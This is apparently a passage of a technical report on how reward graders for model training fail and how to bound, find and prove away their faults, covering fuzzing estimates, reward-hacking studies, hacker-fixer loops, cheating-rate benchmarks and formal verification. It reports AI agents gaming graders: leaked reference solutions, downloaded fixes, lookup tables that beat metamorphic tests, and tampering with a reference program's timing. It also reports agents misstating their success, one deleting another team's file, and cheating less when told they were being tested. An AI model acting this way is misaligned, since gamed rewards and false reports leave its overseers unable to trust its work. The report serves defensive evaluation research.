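Lee and Böhme illustrate this with an imaginary program in which the hundredth input is the first to enter a rarely used region of about 1,000 blocks. This raises the number of blocks seen exactly once from 4 to 1,021, and the estimate from 0.04 to 10.21. They instead count the inputs that contain at least one block seen only once, which rises from 2 to 3 and gives a sensible estimate of 0.03.

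In tests on eight real programs, using random fuzzing without coverage guidance, the new estimate had a median error about one fifth as large as that of the Good-Turing estimate. For SQLite, a database, the chance of reaching new code fell to 1 in 1,000 after 6.4 minutes. A tester using the new method would have known this after 7.2 minutes, compared with 356 minutes using the Good-Turing estimate.

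Both methods greatly overstate the chance of finding a bug, because most new code does not contain one. On four programs with bugs that the fuzzer could find, the new estimate was about 40 to 350 times too high on average, and the Good-Turing estimate was about 125 to 3,600 times too high. These overestimates waste computing time, but they do not make a program look safer than it is.

### How coverage guidance biases the estimate

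The formulas assume that each behaviour keeps the same probability throughout the campaign. A coverage-guided fuzzer breaks this assumption by design. In the earlier example, random bytes have a 1 in 16.8 million chance of starting with "HI!". Once the fuzzer has kept an input that starts with H, random changes to the next two characters succeed about once in 65,536 attempts, and once it has kept one that starts with HI, changes to the third succeed about once in 256. Most of the recorded inputs date from when the crash was much less likely, so an estimate of its current probability based on them is too low. Researchers call this adaptive bias.

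Böhme's first study did not treat it as a serious obstacle. It ran AFL on six programs for a combined 8.2 months and found that the estimates became more accurate as the campaigns went on. Three years later, *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) reported that the standard estimates substantially understate the risk in coverage-guided campaigns. If an engineer stops when the estimated risk reaches an acceptable level, the campaign might need to be orders of magnitude longer for the actual risk to reach that level. The two findings are compatible, since an estimate can improve steadily and still be far too low when the engineer stops.

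Böhme and colleagues proposed two kinds of correction, and Lee and Böhme later tested both, along with a new variant, in 24-hour campaigns on the same eight programs:

| Estimator | How it works | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Reset | Counts only behaviours seen once since the fuzzer last added an input to its corpus | About 2,600 times too low |
| Mean local | Makes a separate estimate for each input in the corpus and combines them | About 70 times too high |
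| Mean local, grouped | Does the same, but counts blocks that appear only in the same input as one | About 33 times too high |

The averages combine very different results from individual programs. The grouped version was too high by a factor of about two for SQLite but more than 600 for JsonCpp, a JSON parser. One reason is that each new input gets a very high default estimate until the fuzzer first mutates it, which inflates the total when the fuzzer adds inputs often.

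For a grader, it is simpler to find faults and bound the failure rate separately. A team can use coverage guidance, or any other method, to find faults and fix them. It can then draw a fresh set of independent responses from a fixed distribution and calculate the bound from those alone. The bound will not reflect the effort spent on the first search, but its assumptions will be true.

### The cost of the next discovery

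A team that has found nothing may consider running the same search for longer. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured how much more searching is likely to help, using more than four years of processor time on nearly 300 programs. Twice as many machines found the same bugs in half the time. But each time they wanted to find a fixed number of additional bugs in the same time, they had to multiply the number of machines.

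In a simplified example, a program has one fault that each input has a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering, another with a 1 in 10,000 chance, another with a 1 in 100,000 chance, and so on. Each new fault takes about ten times as many inputs to find as the one before, but a fuzzer that runs twice as fast still finds any given fault in half the time.

Böhme and Falk apply their result to a company that stops finding bugs with 25,000 machines, switches to 2.5 million for a month, and finds and fixes five more. An attacker running the same fuzzer on 250 million machines would then find at most about five others in a month. More computing power therefore gives an attacker less of an advantage than one might expect.

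Böhme and Falk estimated the results for larger groups of machines by rescaling the times in their existing logs. This assumes that machines share discoveries instantly and without overhead, so a real search would need more machines than they estimate. Most of their data measure coverage or crashes. The direct counts of known vulnerabilities come from very short campaigns on 25 programs, although the pattern there was just as regular.

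The result makes it reasonable for a team whose search found nothing to stop, because another week of the same fuzzing would probably add little. The remaining faults may still matter, however, and the result applies only to continuing the same random search. A person or language model reading the example checker's code could notice the tolerance and try 10,001 on the first attempt.

### Are the estimates reliable?

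Some researchers doubt that a fuzzing campaign that finds nothing supports any conclusion about remaining vulnerabilities. Böhme cites Hamlet and Taylor, who argued that even a year of fuzzing without a discovery gives no confidence that a program is free of vulnerabilities. Spring's *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) concludes that fuzzing provides "little to no empirical evidence" about the vulnerabilities that remain.

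Spring considers a fuzzer that runs for 300 hours and finds nothing. Ecologists can estimate the number of fish in a lake by taking two samples and counting the fish that appear in both. Spring argues that this method does not work for vulnerabilities, because testers often cannot tell whether two crashes have the same cause, and because the method requires statistical independence, which a program's outputs lack. Spring also uses the halting problem to argue that no general method can list all the vulnerabilities in a program.

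Much of the disagreement between Spring and Böhme arises because they address different quantities. Spring asks how many flaws remain, while Böhme estimates the chance that the next input from the same fuzzer reveals one. A program can have infinitely many flaws even if the fuzzer is very unlikely to reveal any. For instance, the example checker wrongly accepts infinitely many pairs of numbers, but a generator limited to AIME answers will never produce one. Spring is right that a campaign that finds nothing cannot show that few flaws exist, but it can show that a particular random search seldom finds them.

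Spring's objection about independence is harder to answer, because adaptive bias is an example of this problem and the corrections for it are still poor. The objection about identifying crashes matters less for the Good-Turing estimate, since a tool can identify paths or blocks automatically. But the tester still has to choose what to count, and that choice can change the estimate.

To judge how complete a campaign is, a tester would like to know the reachable coverage, which is the total amount of code that the fuzzer could ever execute. Calculating it exactly would amount to solving the general problem of verifying software (Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues, 2023, *Reachable Coverage*), so testers have to estimate it. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, report that earlier evaluations found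 these estimates to be systematically too low. An estimate that is too low makes a campaign look more complete than it is.

In *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025) propose two tests of estimates of how much code a fuzzer can reach. They plan to generate 100 large programs in which they know how much code is reachable, and compare the estimates with the true amount. They also plan to test whether the estimates for 32 real programs depend on the unit of counting. The usual method records which code the fuzzer reached in each 15-minute interval. If the estimates are reliable, switching to 60-minute intervals should leave them about the same. However, the paper cites a 2024 study in which estimates of the number of killable mutants did depend on the unit, so the coverage estimates may too.

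Attanayake and colleagues plan to test a proposed stopping rule, according to which adaptive bias becomes negligible once the number of behaviours seen exactly once falls to the number seen exactly twice. The rule has been proved only for the case where all behaviours are equally likely, which is never true of real programs. Both papers are registered reports, which describe an experiment before the researchers carry it out, so neither settles the question.

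A more modest approach is to predict only the near future. In *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Lee and colleagues try to forecast how quickly a campaign will reach new code, so that a team can plan to stop when the rate falls below, for example, 10 new branches per 15 minutes. However, a low rate of new branches is not evidence that the verdicts from branches already reached are right.

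### Wrong verdicts on familiar paths

All coverage-based estimates count program behaviours, and a false acceptance is often not a new behaviour. In the worked example, 2,100 responses took the path on which the numerical step accepts. Suppose 300 of them were wrong answers, such as 10,001 for 10,000. They execute the same branches as the correct answers, so the number of paths seen once is still three and the estimated discovery probability is still 0.03%, but the checker has falsely accepted 3% of all responses.

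The estimate bounds the chance of an error only if an oracle recognises errors when they occur. Böhme makes the same point about security. If a fuzzer can detect memory errors but not an attack that gains extra privileges, its statistical guarantee covers only memory errors.

The 3/n bound has this limitation too. If the oracle recognises only a share s of the failures, then n clean tests limit the failures it can recognise to 3/n, and the bound on all failures becomes

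p ≈ 3 ÷ (s × n)

Suppose people review 10,000 of a judge's verdicts, find nothing wrong, and would notice 60% of its mistakes. The upper bound on the judge's error rate is then 0.05%, rather than the 0.03% it would be if they noticed every mistake. A team can estimate the share of mistakes that reviewers notice by mixing in verdicts it knows to be wrong and counting how many they catch, though deliberate mistakes may be easier to spot than real ones. If the oracle shares a fault with the grader, it can't detect that fault, so no number of clean tests limits how often the fault occurs.

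A tester can reduce the problem by defining behaviours more finely, since Böhme's framework does not require them to be paths. For an answer checker, a behaviour could combine the path, the number of digits in the reference and how the generator altered the response. The first time the checker accepts a five-digit answer that is off by one would then count as a new behaviour, even though the path is familiar, and a person could look at it. But if the generator never produces a five-digit answer, the estimated discovery probability will still fall towards zero even though the fault remains.

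## Does a clean search hold against a model that seeks reward?

When tests find no faults, the resulting upper bound on the fault rate holds only for the input distribution that the tester sampled. Training shifts the model's responses towards whatever the grader accepts, so a fault that was rare enough for 10,000 tests to miss may become common.

The distribution also shifts because a better model writes different responses. Gupta and Joshi describe a grader without reference answers that rejected 68% of the wrong responses from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. They suspect that audits of a fixed set of responses understate how often a policy in training will produce exploits, but they found no study that measured this directly.

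### An exploit that starts at one in a million

Suppose a team samples 10,000 responses from a policy before training, labels them all and finds no false acceptances. By the 3/n rule, the 95% upper bound on the false-acceptance rate is about 0.03%. Suppose also that the policy has a one-in-a-million chance of writing an exploit that works on every problem. The bound is correct, since the true rate is 300 times lower, but the search had only a 1% chance of finding the exploit.

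Training then runs for 2,000 steps with 512 responses per step, or about a million responses. The chance that the exploit appears at least once is 64%. Its effect depends on the other responses to the same problem. If the grader accepts m of the eight responses in a group, group relative policy optimization gives each accepted response a weight of

√((8 − m) ÷ m)

The exploit gets +2.65 if the other seven responses fail, +0.77 if the grader accepts four of them, and 0 if it accepts them all. An exploit therefore gains the most on problems the policy cannot yet solve.

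The update makes the exploit more probable, so it appears again sooner, and the next reward raises its probability further. If every reward multiplies the probability by the same factor and nothing lowers it in between, the average wait from the first appearance until the exploit is common is as follows:

| Factor by which one reward raises the probability | Further responses | Further steps |
|---|---|---|
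| 1.1 | 10,000,000 | 19,500 |
| 2 | 1,000,000 | 1,950 |
| 10 | 111,000 | 217 |

The factor depends on the learning rate and on how much rewarding the exploit on one problem makes it more likely on others. If an exploit took half the run to appear, it could dominate well before the end with a factor of 10, but the run would probably finish first with a factor of 1.1.

An exploit can also die out if its probability is lowered by updates from other responses or by the penalty some teams add to the reward for drifting from the original model. Suppose the exploit appears early, the reward doubles its probability to two in a million, and other updates then halve that probability every 250,000 responses. The chance that it never appears again is 49%. An exploit is also less likely to spread if it works on only one problem or only some of the time.

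Runs with the same set-up can end differently, so one training run without exploits is weak evidence that the next will have none. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the policy could overwrite its own test harness, and it learned to do so in two of eight runs. In the study where five of ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty responses, this behavior became fixed within about 170 steps.

### How planted errors spread

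Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted errors in a grader and watched what training did with them. They trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, so an exact checker could always supply the truth. Each run had 500 steps of 256 responses. The table shows how often the trained models answered new sums correctly:

| Grader used in training | Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | OLMo 3, 7 billion parameters |
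|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of the wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common LaTeX format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts any answer within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

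The random errors did much less damage than the last three, because a policy can't learn to produce them. The rejected format also did little harm, because the models switched to another format.

The two trigger words had very different effects. With "Certainly", the models opened with the word and then worked through the sum, mostly correctly. Accuracy plateaued once the grader was accepting nearly every response, because there was little left to learn from. With "python", the models wrote something that looked like Python code and made up its output, since nothing ran the code. Training reinforced this habit in place of real arithmetic, and accuracy collapsed.

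Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with two quantities. One is how often the trigger appears before training. The other is its conditional advantage:

conditional advantage = average weight that an exact grader would give to responses containing the trigger

A positive value means that responses with the trigger are more often correct than others. They tested this on about 60 three-word phrases, with a separate training run for each. Four of them show the pattern:

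| Phrase that the grader accepts | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Correct answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

The first two phrases had almost the same conditional advantage, but the more frequent one led the model to repeat its instructions instead of answering. The rarer one faded because correct answers did not reinforce it. Phrases with a positive advantage spread even when they were rare, because they became more common along with correct answers.

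The models never exploited some of the planted errors. When the grader accepted "python" responses only half the time, training went much as it did without errors. The trigger was still more likely to be rewarded at the start, when only about one response in five was correct, but the models had probably learned to do the sums before it could spread. In another run, an instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, and it learned as if the grader had no fault.

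The same study tested the kind of fault the example checker has. With a loose numerical tolerance, the checker was accepting nearly every wrong answer by about step 50. The instruction-tuned model, which could already get close to the right answer, collapsed at every tolerance except one part in 10,000, which is the example checker's setting. Even at that setting, its accuracy levelled off too low.

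Choosing the checker with the lower false-acceptance rate before training can mean choosing the more harmful one. Egashira and colleagues halved a checker's accepted range so that it lay entirely above or below the correct answer. The checker then accepted fewer wrong answers at the start of training, but the models ended up less accurate, apparently because the reward pushed them towards answers that were always too high or always too low.

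The experiments do not show what happens to very rare exploits. The rarest phrases appeared in about 5% of responses, 50,000 times as often as the one-in-a-million exploit. That exploit would have only a 12% chance of appearing even once in a run of 128,000 responses. The errors were also artificial and the task was simple, although a 32-billion-parameter model gave the same pattern.

### Weak tests that did little harm

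Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied unplanted faults in the original tests for MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. These tests accept some wrong programs. Zhang trained copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 of the tasks for 400 steps. Half of the runs used the original tests as the reward, about three per task, and the other half used about 105 extra tests per task. Zhang chose the main comparisons in advance and ran each version five times.

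The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but hardly affected what the models learned. On new tasks, which Zhang always graded with the extra tests, the solve rate of the models trained on the weak tests was only 0.20 percentage points lower, with a 95% upper bound of 0.75 points on the difference.

The false acceptances did not increase during training. They reached their usual level within the first few steps, and the untrained model was already writing the same wrong programs. The programs did not look like deliberate cheating. Zhang repeated the experiment with two other small models and found no increase there either. In this case, a search before training gave a good forecast. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. That count had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the number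 of false acceptances later rewarded on each task.

The two studies' results most likely differ because one error could be used more widely than the other. A response containing "python" earned the reward on every sum, so what the model learned on one problem worked on the next. An incorrect program that passes the three tests of one MBPP task usually earns nothing on another. In addition, about half of Zhang's false acceptances were correct programs that the extra tests had wrongly failed, so rewarding them did no harm.

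Zhang's experiment used small models and short runs. A larger model might discover a trick that works across many test suites, such as detecting that a test is running. Zhang's result is therefore better evidence for tolerating scattered gaps in individual test suites than for tolerating a fault in code that every task shares.

### When an exploit is out of reach

A team can ignore a fault that nothing in the training run can trigger. This is clearest when the fault depends on inputs the team controls, such as the reference answers. The example checker's tolerance fault cannot affect training on AIME problems, whatever the policy writes, because every correct answer is below 1,000. A short program can scan the reference answers to confirm that they are all below that limit.

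Showing that a policy will never write a particular response is much harder. Suppose a run will generate a million responses and the team wants at most a 1% chance that an exploit appears in any of them. The exploit's probability per response must be below one in 100 million. Showing this by sampling would take about 300 million clean responses, 300 times as many as the run itself, and the result would apply only to the policy as it was before training.

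An exploit can also spread before any training update. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, using six frontier models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it also cheated. Cheating carried over to new problems. When the record for the next problem was empty, the cheating rate was 70% among agents previously exposed to an accepted cheat, compared with 32% among those whose earlier record had also been empty. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

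If a policy trains in teams that share messages, one agent's rare discovery could earn rewards for the whole team. An estimate based on agents working alone would miss this.

A stronger argument for ignoring an exploit is that the policy lacks the access the exploit requires. For example, a policy cannot rewrite tests on a machine it cannot reach. But the team has to test that the barrier works, and a policy can often do more with its access than the team expects.

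### Attackers who can read the grader

AI attackers can explore some of that list. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) examined 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks in which an agent works on a computer through typed commands. They told three frontier models to pass each task's grader without doing the task, and without showing them the grader's code. A language-model judge removed the attempts that had solved the task properly, about a quarter of those that passed. The remaining attempts passed the graders of 323 tasks, or 16%.

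To repair such graders, Zhong and colleagues alternate three AI agents:

- The hacker tries to earn full reward without doing the task.
- The fixer edits the grader to reject the exploit.
- The solver attempts the task honestly, and the edit is kept only if the solver still passes.

The hacker gets up to three attempts per round, and the loop ends when all three fail or after ten rounds. Three failures alone are weak evidence that the grader is secure, since the 95% upper bound on the hacker's success rate would be 63% even if the attempts were independent. Letting the hacker read the grader's code and having fixers on different tasks share their repairs make the search stronger.

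Gemini 3 Flash, a fairly weak model, played both hacker and fixer. Zhong and colleagues then tested the repaired graders against stronger models that could not read the code:

| Benchmark | Attacker | Success before repair | Success after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench | Gemini 3.1 Pro, told of known exploits | 62% | 0% |
| KernelBench | Gemini 3.1 Pro, no hints | 76% | 0% |
| KernelBench | Claude Opus 4.7, no hints | 61% | 0% |
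| Terminal Bench | Gemini 3.1 Pro, told of known exploits | 50% | 39% |
| Terminal Bench | Gemini 3.1 Pro, no hints | 39% | 17% |

KernelBench tasks involve writing fast programs for graphics processors, and the 100 tasks in the experiment share one grader. A repair made on one task therefore protected all of them, and the 0% results apply to a single, thoroughly repaired grader. Terminal Bench has different tests for each task, so fewer repairs carried over, and attacks based on known exploits succeeded only somewhat less often than before the repairs.

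The repairs also caused a new fault on KernelBench, where a stored reference solution replaced the solver to save time. The reference solution didn't use one of the legitimate methods of compiling code, so nobody noticed when the fixer blocked that method along with the exploits. The repaired grader would reject programs that used the method even if they contained no exploits.

One KernelBench exploit shows how much access to the code can matter. The grader scores speed by dividing the reference program's running time by the submitted program's, so a response can raise its score by tampering with the reference to slow it down. Attackers who could read the code found this exploit twice, while those who couldn't never tried it in 49 attempts on the task.

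If the 49 attempts were independent, they justify only this bound:

1 − 0.05^(1/49) = 5.9%

If the attackers used the exploit in one attempt in 17 on average, they would still have a 5% chance of missing it in all 49 attempts. If the true rate were one in 1,000, they would miss it 95% of the time, yet a policy that made 10,000 attempts in training would use it about ten times even if reinforcement didn't raise that rate. A clean result from 49 attempts therefore doesn't rule out an exploit that training would almost certainly find.

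An attacker who can read the grader can reason about how to exploit it instead of sampling responses until one succeeds. If it sees the division, for example, it can work out what would make the reference time larger. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) similarly uses coding agents to audit benchmarks, drawing on eight types of flaw that recur in past incidents. But what an attacker finds still depends on its skill. In Rajan's audit, a stronger model exploited far more tasks.

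### A training run as a search

Ray's simple optimisers found planted faults by pursuing reward. A real training run does the same on a much larger scale. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes such a run at the company General Reasoning, which trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work in teams of up to nine agents. The model trained in 147 environments, each a collection of tasks with tools and a grader.

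The company audited the environments before training but kept finding faults afterwards. During the run, it merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories. It searched the training records every one to three days, covering 10,000 to 100,000 sessions each time. It looked for suspicious commands, many sessions with exactly the same score, and odd features in the three best sessions of each environment.

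The most common fault, found in 60 environments, was that agents received some form of the reference solution, usually in feedback or error messages. Other graders gave too much credit for a constant answer. In one environment, where agents had to build an interpreter, a program that reported an error for every input earned 75% of the best honest score, and 53 of 225 sessions ended with exactly that result.

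When one shortcut was closed, the agents often found another. In one set of software repair tasks, the project's stored history contained the official fix. After the company removed it, agents in 24 of the 66 sessions in one audit downloaded the project or the fix from the internet instead. Those sessions earned an average reward of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the others. A barrier could also fail without anyone noticing. One sandbox meant to stop agents from using existing software in place of their own had never worked, and the grader had silently run the programs without it.

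Another exploit defeated a metamorphic test. Agents had to write a compiler, and the grader ran it on altered copies of the public test programs to catch memorised outputs. The copies differed from the originals only in variable names and spacing. One agent built a table that matched each program to its output, ignoring names and spacing. It gave the right result on all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, while the best honest compiler scored 289. When the company also rewrote constants and added redundant brackets, the table failed on 98.6% of the programs. As with the renamed train problems, each kind of alteration defeats only the exploits that depend on what it changes.

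Some of the 305 fixes repaired tasks that were impossible to solve, and others addressed weaknesses that the audits found but no agent had used, so the total is not a count of exploits the policy discovered. But the run is good evidence that an audit before training leaves a lot for the policy to find. It also shows the disadvantage of relying on training to find exploits, because the model has usually been rewarded for an exploit by the time an engineer sees it.

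### How often current models cheat

In December 2026, news outlets reported that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat much less than their rivals. The reports drew on the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, where the security company Gray Swan publishes test results for each model. Its test of reward hacking, or cheating to complete a task, has 25 scenarios. These come from 11 environments, and each variant runs five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

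| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The rates for the GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 models are from the tracker's front page. The Claude and Grok rates are from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), and the Gemini 3.8 Flash rate is from Faisal. The results support the comparison between companies, but they are weaker evidence that rates have fallen over time, because they compare different models on one test, and a cheaper model may cheat more than a flagship of the same age. The test also counts behavior other than fooling a grader, such as one scenario in which an agent asked to free up disk space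 deleted a file that another team was using.

Other tests give different rates of cheating. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* reports rates from 0% to 13.9% for 13 frontier models on tasks with natural shortcuts. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found that all five frontier models it tested cheated on cybersecurity tasks. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Selena Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. These numbers are hard to compare because each depends on how tempting the shortcuts are and what counts as cheating.

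A low cheating rate may also reflect a model's awareness that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat. Adding one line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut its cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but cut the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 still exploited a weak grader on a separate task. The study took only a couple of days and the comparison covers one environment, but it gives a reason to doubt that a rate measured in an obvious test will hold elsewhere.

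Even an accurate rate applies only to the model before further training. If the training tasks offered similar opportunities to cheat, a policy that cheats in 0.8% of runs would produce about 8,000 cheating responses in a million, while the one-in-a-million example had just one. The training algorithm would have many of them to reinforce, so a team that starts from a well-behaved model still needs a sound grader.

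### What scripts and attackers each find

Scripted searches are better than AI attackers at finding grader errors that save the policy no work, as Rajan's altered outputs showed for scientific graders. An AI attacker has little reason to submit 10,001 when the correct answer is 10,000, but a property test can try thousands of such answers. These grader errors still matter in training, because an honest policy can give one of these wrong answers by accident and receive the reward.

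Scripts are also good at measuring how a trivial strategy would score. Zarov and colleagues simulated a program that guessed at random whether each cryptographic test case was valid. It would have scored about 12,200, eight times as much as a partial but honest solution. They now check that programs which always pass, always fail or return nothing score about zero. A script can run these checks in every environment after every change to the grader.

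AI attackers are better than generators that alter answers at finding exploits that take several steps or use something outside the response. Such a generator will never slow down the reference program, download a fix or build a table that survives renaming, because these are actions in the environment rather than variations on an answer. An engineer could write a script for any of these exploits, but only after thinking of it. Someone also has to check an attacker's successes, since some turn out to be honest solutions.

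Running the scripts first makes sense because they take few resources, and fixing what they find keeps the attackers from using their attempts on obvious faults. The attackers should then get the grader's code, even if the policy will never see it, because a policy can make far more attempts than any team can give an attacker.

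## Can anyone prove that a grader has no exploit?

A proof covers every possible response, including those that scripts and attackers never try. Howden's result rules out a method that works for every program, but people can still prove particular graders correct, and answer checkers are often small enough to attempt this. Each proof relies on a stated set of inputs, a description of the code and a definition of the right verdict, and an exploit can survive if any of these doesn't match the grader in use.

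### Trying every small input

The most direct way to prove that a grader has no exploit is to run it on every possible input. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so an AIME checker has a million possible pairs of reference and response. Testing them all takes under three hours on one processor at 10 milliseconds per pair. If the checker accepts the 1,000 matching pairs and rejects the other 999,000, it makes no errors on these pairs. The proof assumes that the checker's verdict depends only on the two numbers, and that other code rejects every response that is not a whole number in that range.

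The number of inputs soon becomes too large to test them all. There are about 7.7 billion strings of five printable characters, and testing each one against a single reference would take almost two and a half years at the same speed. Testers can instead check everything up to a chosen size, called the scope. Daniel Jackson's tool Alloy does this for software designs, using a solver for logical formulas to look for flaws (Jackson, 2019). If Alloy finds no counterexample, none exists within the scope, but a larger one may.

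The argument for stopping at a small scope is the small-scope hypothesis. Momtahan's *Towards A Small Model Theorem for Alloy* states it as "most bugs occur at small enough scopes to be checked". This empirical claim has some support. For example, *Finding Bugs with Specification-Based Testing is Easy!* (2021) reports diminishing benefits from larger scopes in experiments with the programming language Whiley.

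The example checker shows how the hypothesis can fail. A tester who tried all 100 million pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 9,999 would find no errors. Extending the range to 10,000 would expose two, because the checker accepts 10,000 when the answer is 9,999 and vice versa.

Sometimes a tester can prove that a scope is large enough. Momtahan describes theorems that give a threshold for some formulas. If a formula has no counterexample at its threshold, it has none at all. The example checker has such a threshold. Two different whole numbers are at least 1 apart, so a relative tolerance r can cause an error only if the larger number is at least 1/r. The threshold is 10,000 here, and a billion with Python's default tolerance. But a tester has to read the code to find the tolerance, and a tester who knows the tolerance can solve for the errors directly.

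### Solving for every error at once

Symbolic execution automates that calculation. A tool runs the program with symbols in place of particular inputs and records the conditions that an input must meet to follow each path. It then passes those conditions to a constraint solver, along with the condition that the verdict is wrong. The solver either returns an input that meets them all or shows that none exists.

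For the example checker, let g be the correct answer and a the response, both whole numbers. The numerical step accepts a wrong answer exactly when

a ≠ g and |a − g| ≤ max(|a|, |g|) ÷ 10,000

A solver would quickly return a pair such as 9,999 and 10,000, which a coverage-guided fuzzer could reach only by luck.

The two conditions also describe every error of this kind. For a positive g, the checker accepts every wrong whole number from g − g/10,000 to g + g/9,999. The upper limit is slightly further from g because the rule uses the larger of the two numbers.

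An engineer can remove all these errors by comparing the numbers exactly whenever the reference is a whole number. The checker then accepts only if a = g, which contradicts a ≠ g, so the solver reports that no error exists for whole numbers of any size. Two details of the repair matter:

- The exact comparison must be able to reject. If it is just another step that can accept, 10,001 still reaches the numerical step.
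- It must apply whenever the reference is a whole number, however the response is written. Otherwise a policy could write 10,001.0 and skip it.

The solver's description of the code must also match what the computer does. The inequality assumes exact arithmetic, but a checker that uses Python's floating-point numbers turns every positive whole number with 310 or more digits into infinity, so it would treat any two of them as equal. Python's whole-number type avoids this problem.

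Symbolic execution works well on short functions like this one. In larger programs, each branch or loop can multiply the number of paths, and some conditions are hard to solve, such as those involving products of unknowns or cryptographic functions. Testers often have to limit the search or replace symbols with particular values, so the result is no longer a proof for every input.

### The rest of the checker

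The proof covers only one part of the checker, its comparison of two whole numbers. Gupta and Joshi identify the checker as one of four places where errors enter. The proof does not cover the other three, which are the reference answer, the extraction of the response's answer, and any access that lets the policy alter the checker or its environment.

A grader that compares answers correctly can still be exploited through the way it extracts them. Suppose it extracts every number in a response and accepts the response if any of them matches the correct answer. A response that lists all the numbers from 0 to 999 would earn the reward on every AIME problem. Extraction also affects honest responses, and in one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, it shifted scores on the MATH benchmark by up to 10 points.

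The symbolic step relies on a computer algebra system, which is far too large to analyse in the same way. No algorithm can decide in general whether two mathematical expressions are equal, so these systems use simplification rules that may fail or contain bugs. The reference can also be wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20% of the labels are wrong in PRM800K, a collection of labelled steps from maths solutions.

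It is often easier to remove a grader's tolerance, algebra and text search than to prove them correct. A team can require the answer in a separate field, written only in digits with no leading zeros. The grader then accepts only a string identical to the reference, so exactly one string earns the reward on each problem.

The strict format rejects correct answers written in other ways, so the prompt has to explain the format. It also doesn't suit tasks with many valid answers, such as writing a program. If a team allows too few possible answers, guessing becomes a good strategy. A policy that guesses on questions with four options earns the reward a quarter of the time, even if the grader is perfect.

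### What a proof checker certifies

Proof checkers such as Lean can grade a much wider range of work with a similar guarantee. The model writes a proof, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. If the kernel accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's rules and the axioms the proof uses, but that statement may differ from the intended problem.

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, looked for such mismatches in five Lean benchmarks. Their automatic checkers produced 4,833 findings, mostly warnings about Lean's conventions for operations that mathematicians leave undefined or that give a different result in ordinary arithmetic. The main kinds were as follows:

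| Finding | Number | What can go wrong in Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Possible division by zero | 1,518 | 2 ÷ 0 equals 0 |
| Subtraction of natural numbers | 796 | 2 − 3 equals 0 |
| Function outside its usual domain | 540 | The square root of −1 equals 0 |
| Division of integers | 538 | 7 ÷ 2 equals 3 |
| Unproved axiom | 199 | A proof can cite a claim that nobody has proved |
| Counterexample | 79 | The statement is false |

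The total is not the number of faulty problems, because it covers 13 versions of the five benchmarks, so the same problem can appear several times, and because many warnings are harmless. A language model that reviewed the warnings for one benchmark dismissed about a third of them. The strongest evidence is the 398 findings that come with a mechanical proof of the fault. These include the 199 axioms (all in a benchmark called ProverBench), the 79 counterexamples, and theorems that are vacuous because their assumptions contradict each other.

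A vacuous theorem, one whose assumptions contradict each other, is an exploit because anything follows from a contradiction. One problem concerned the shortest period of a repeating sequence of letters. The formal version required that no smaller number be a period, but did not exclude zero. Shifting a sequence by zero places leaves it unchanged, so no sequence could meet the requirement, and a model could prove the theorem without doing any of the intended mathematics. The benchmark's maintainers have since corrected the statement.

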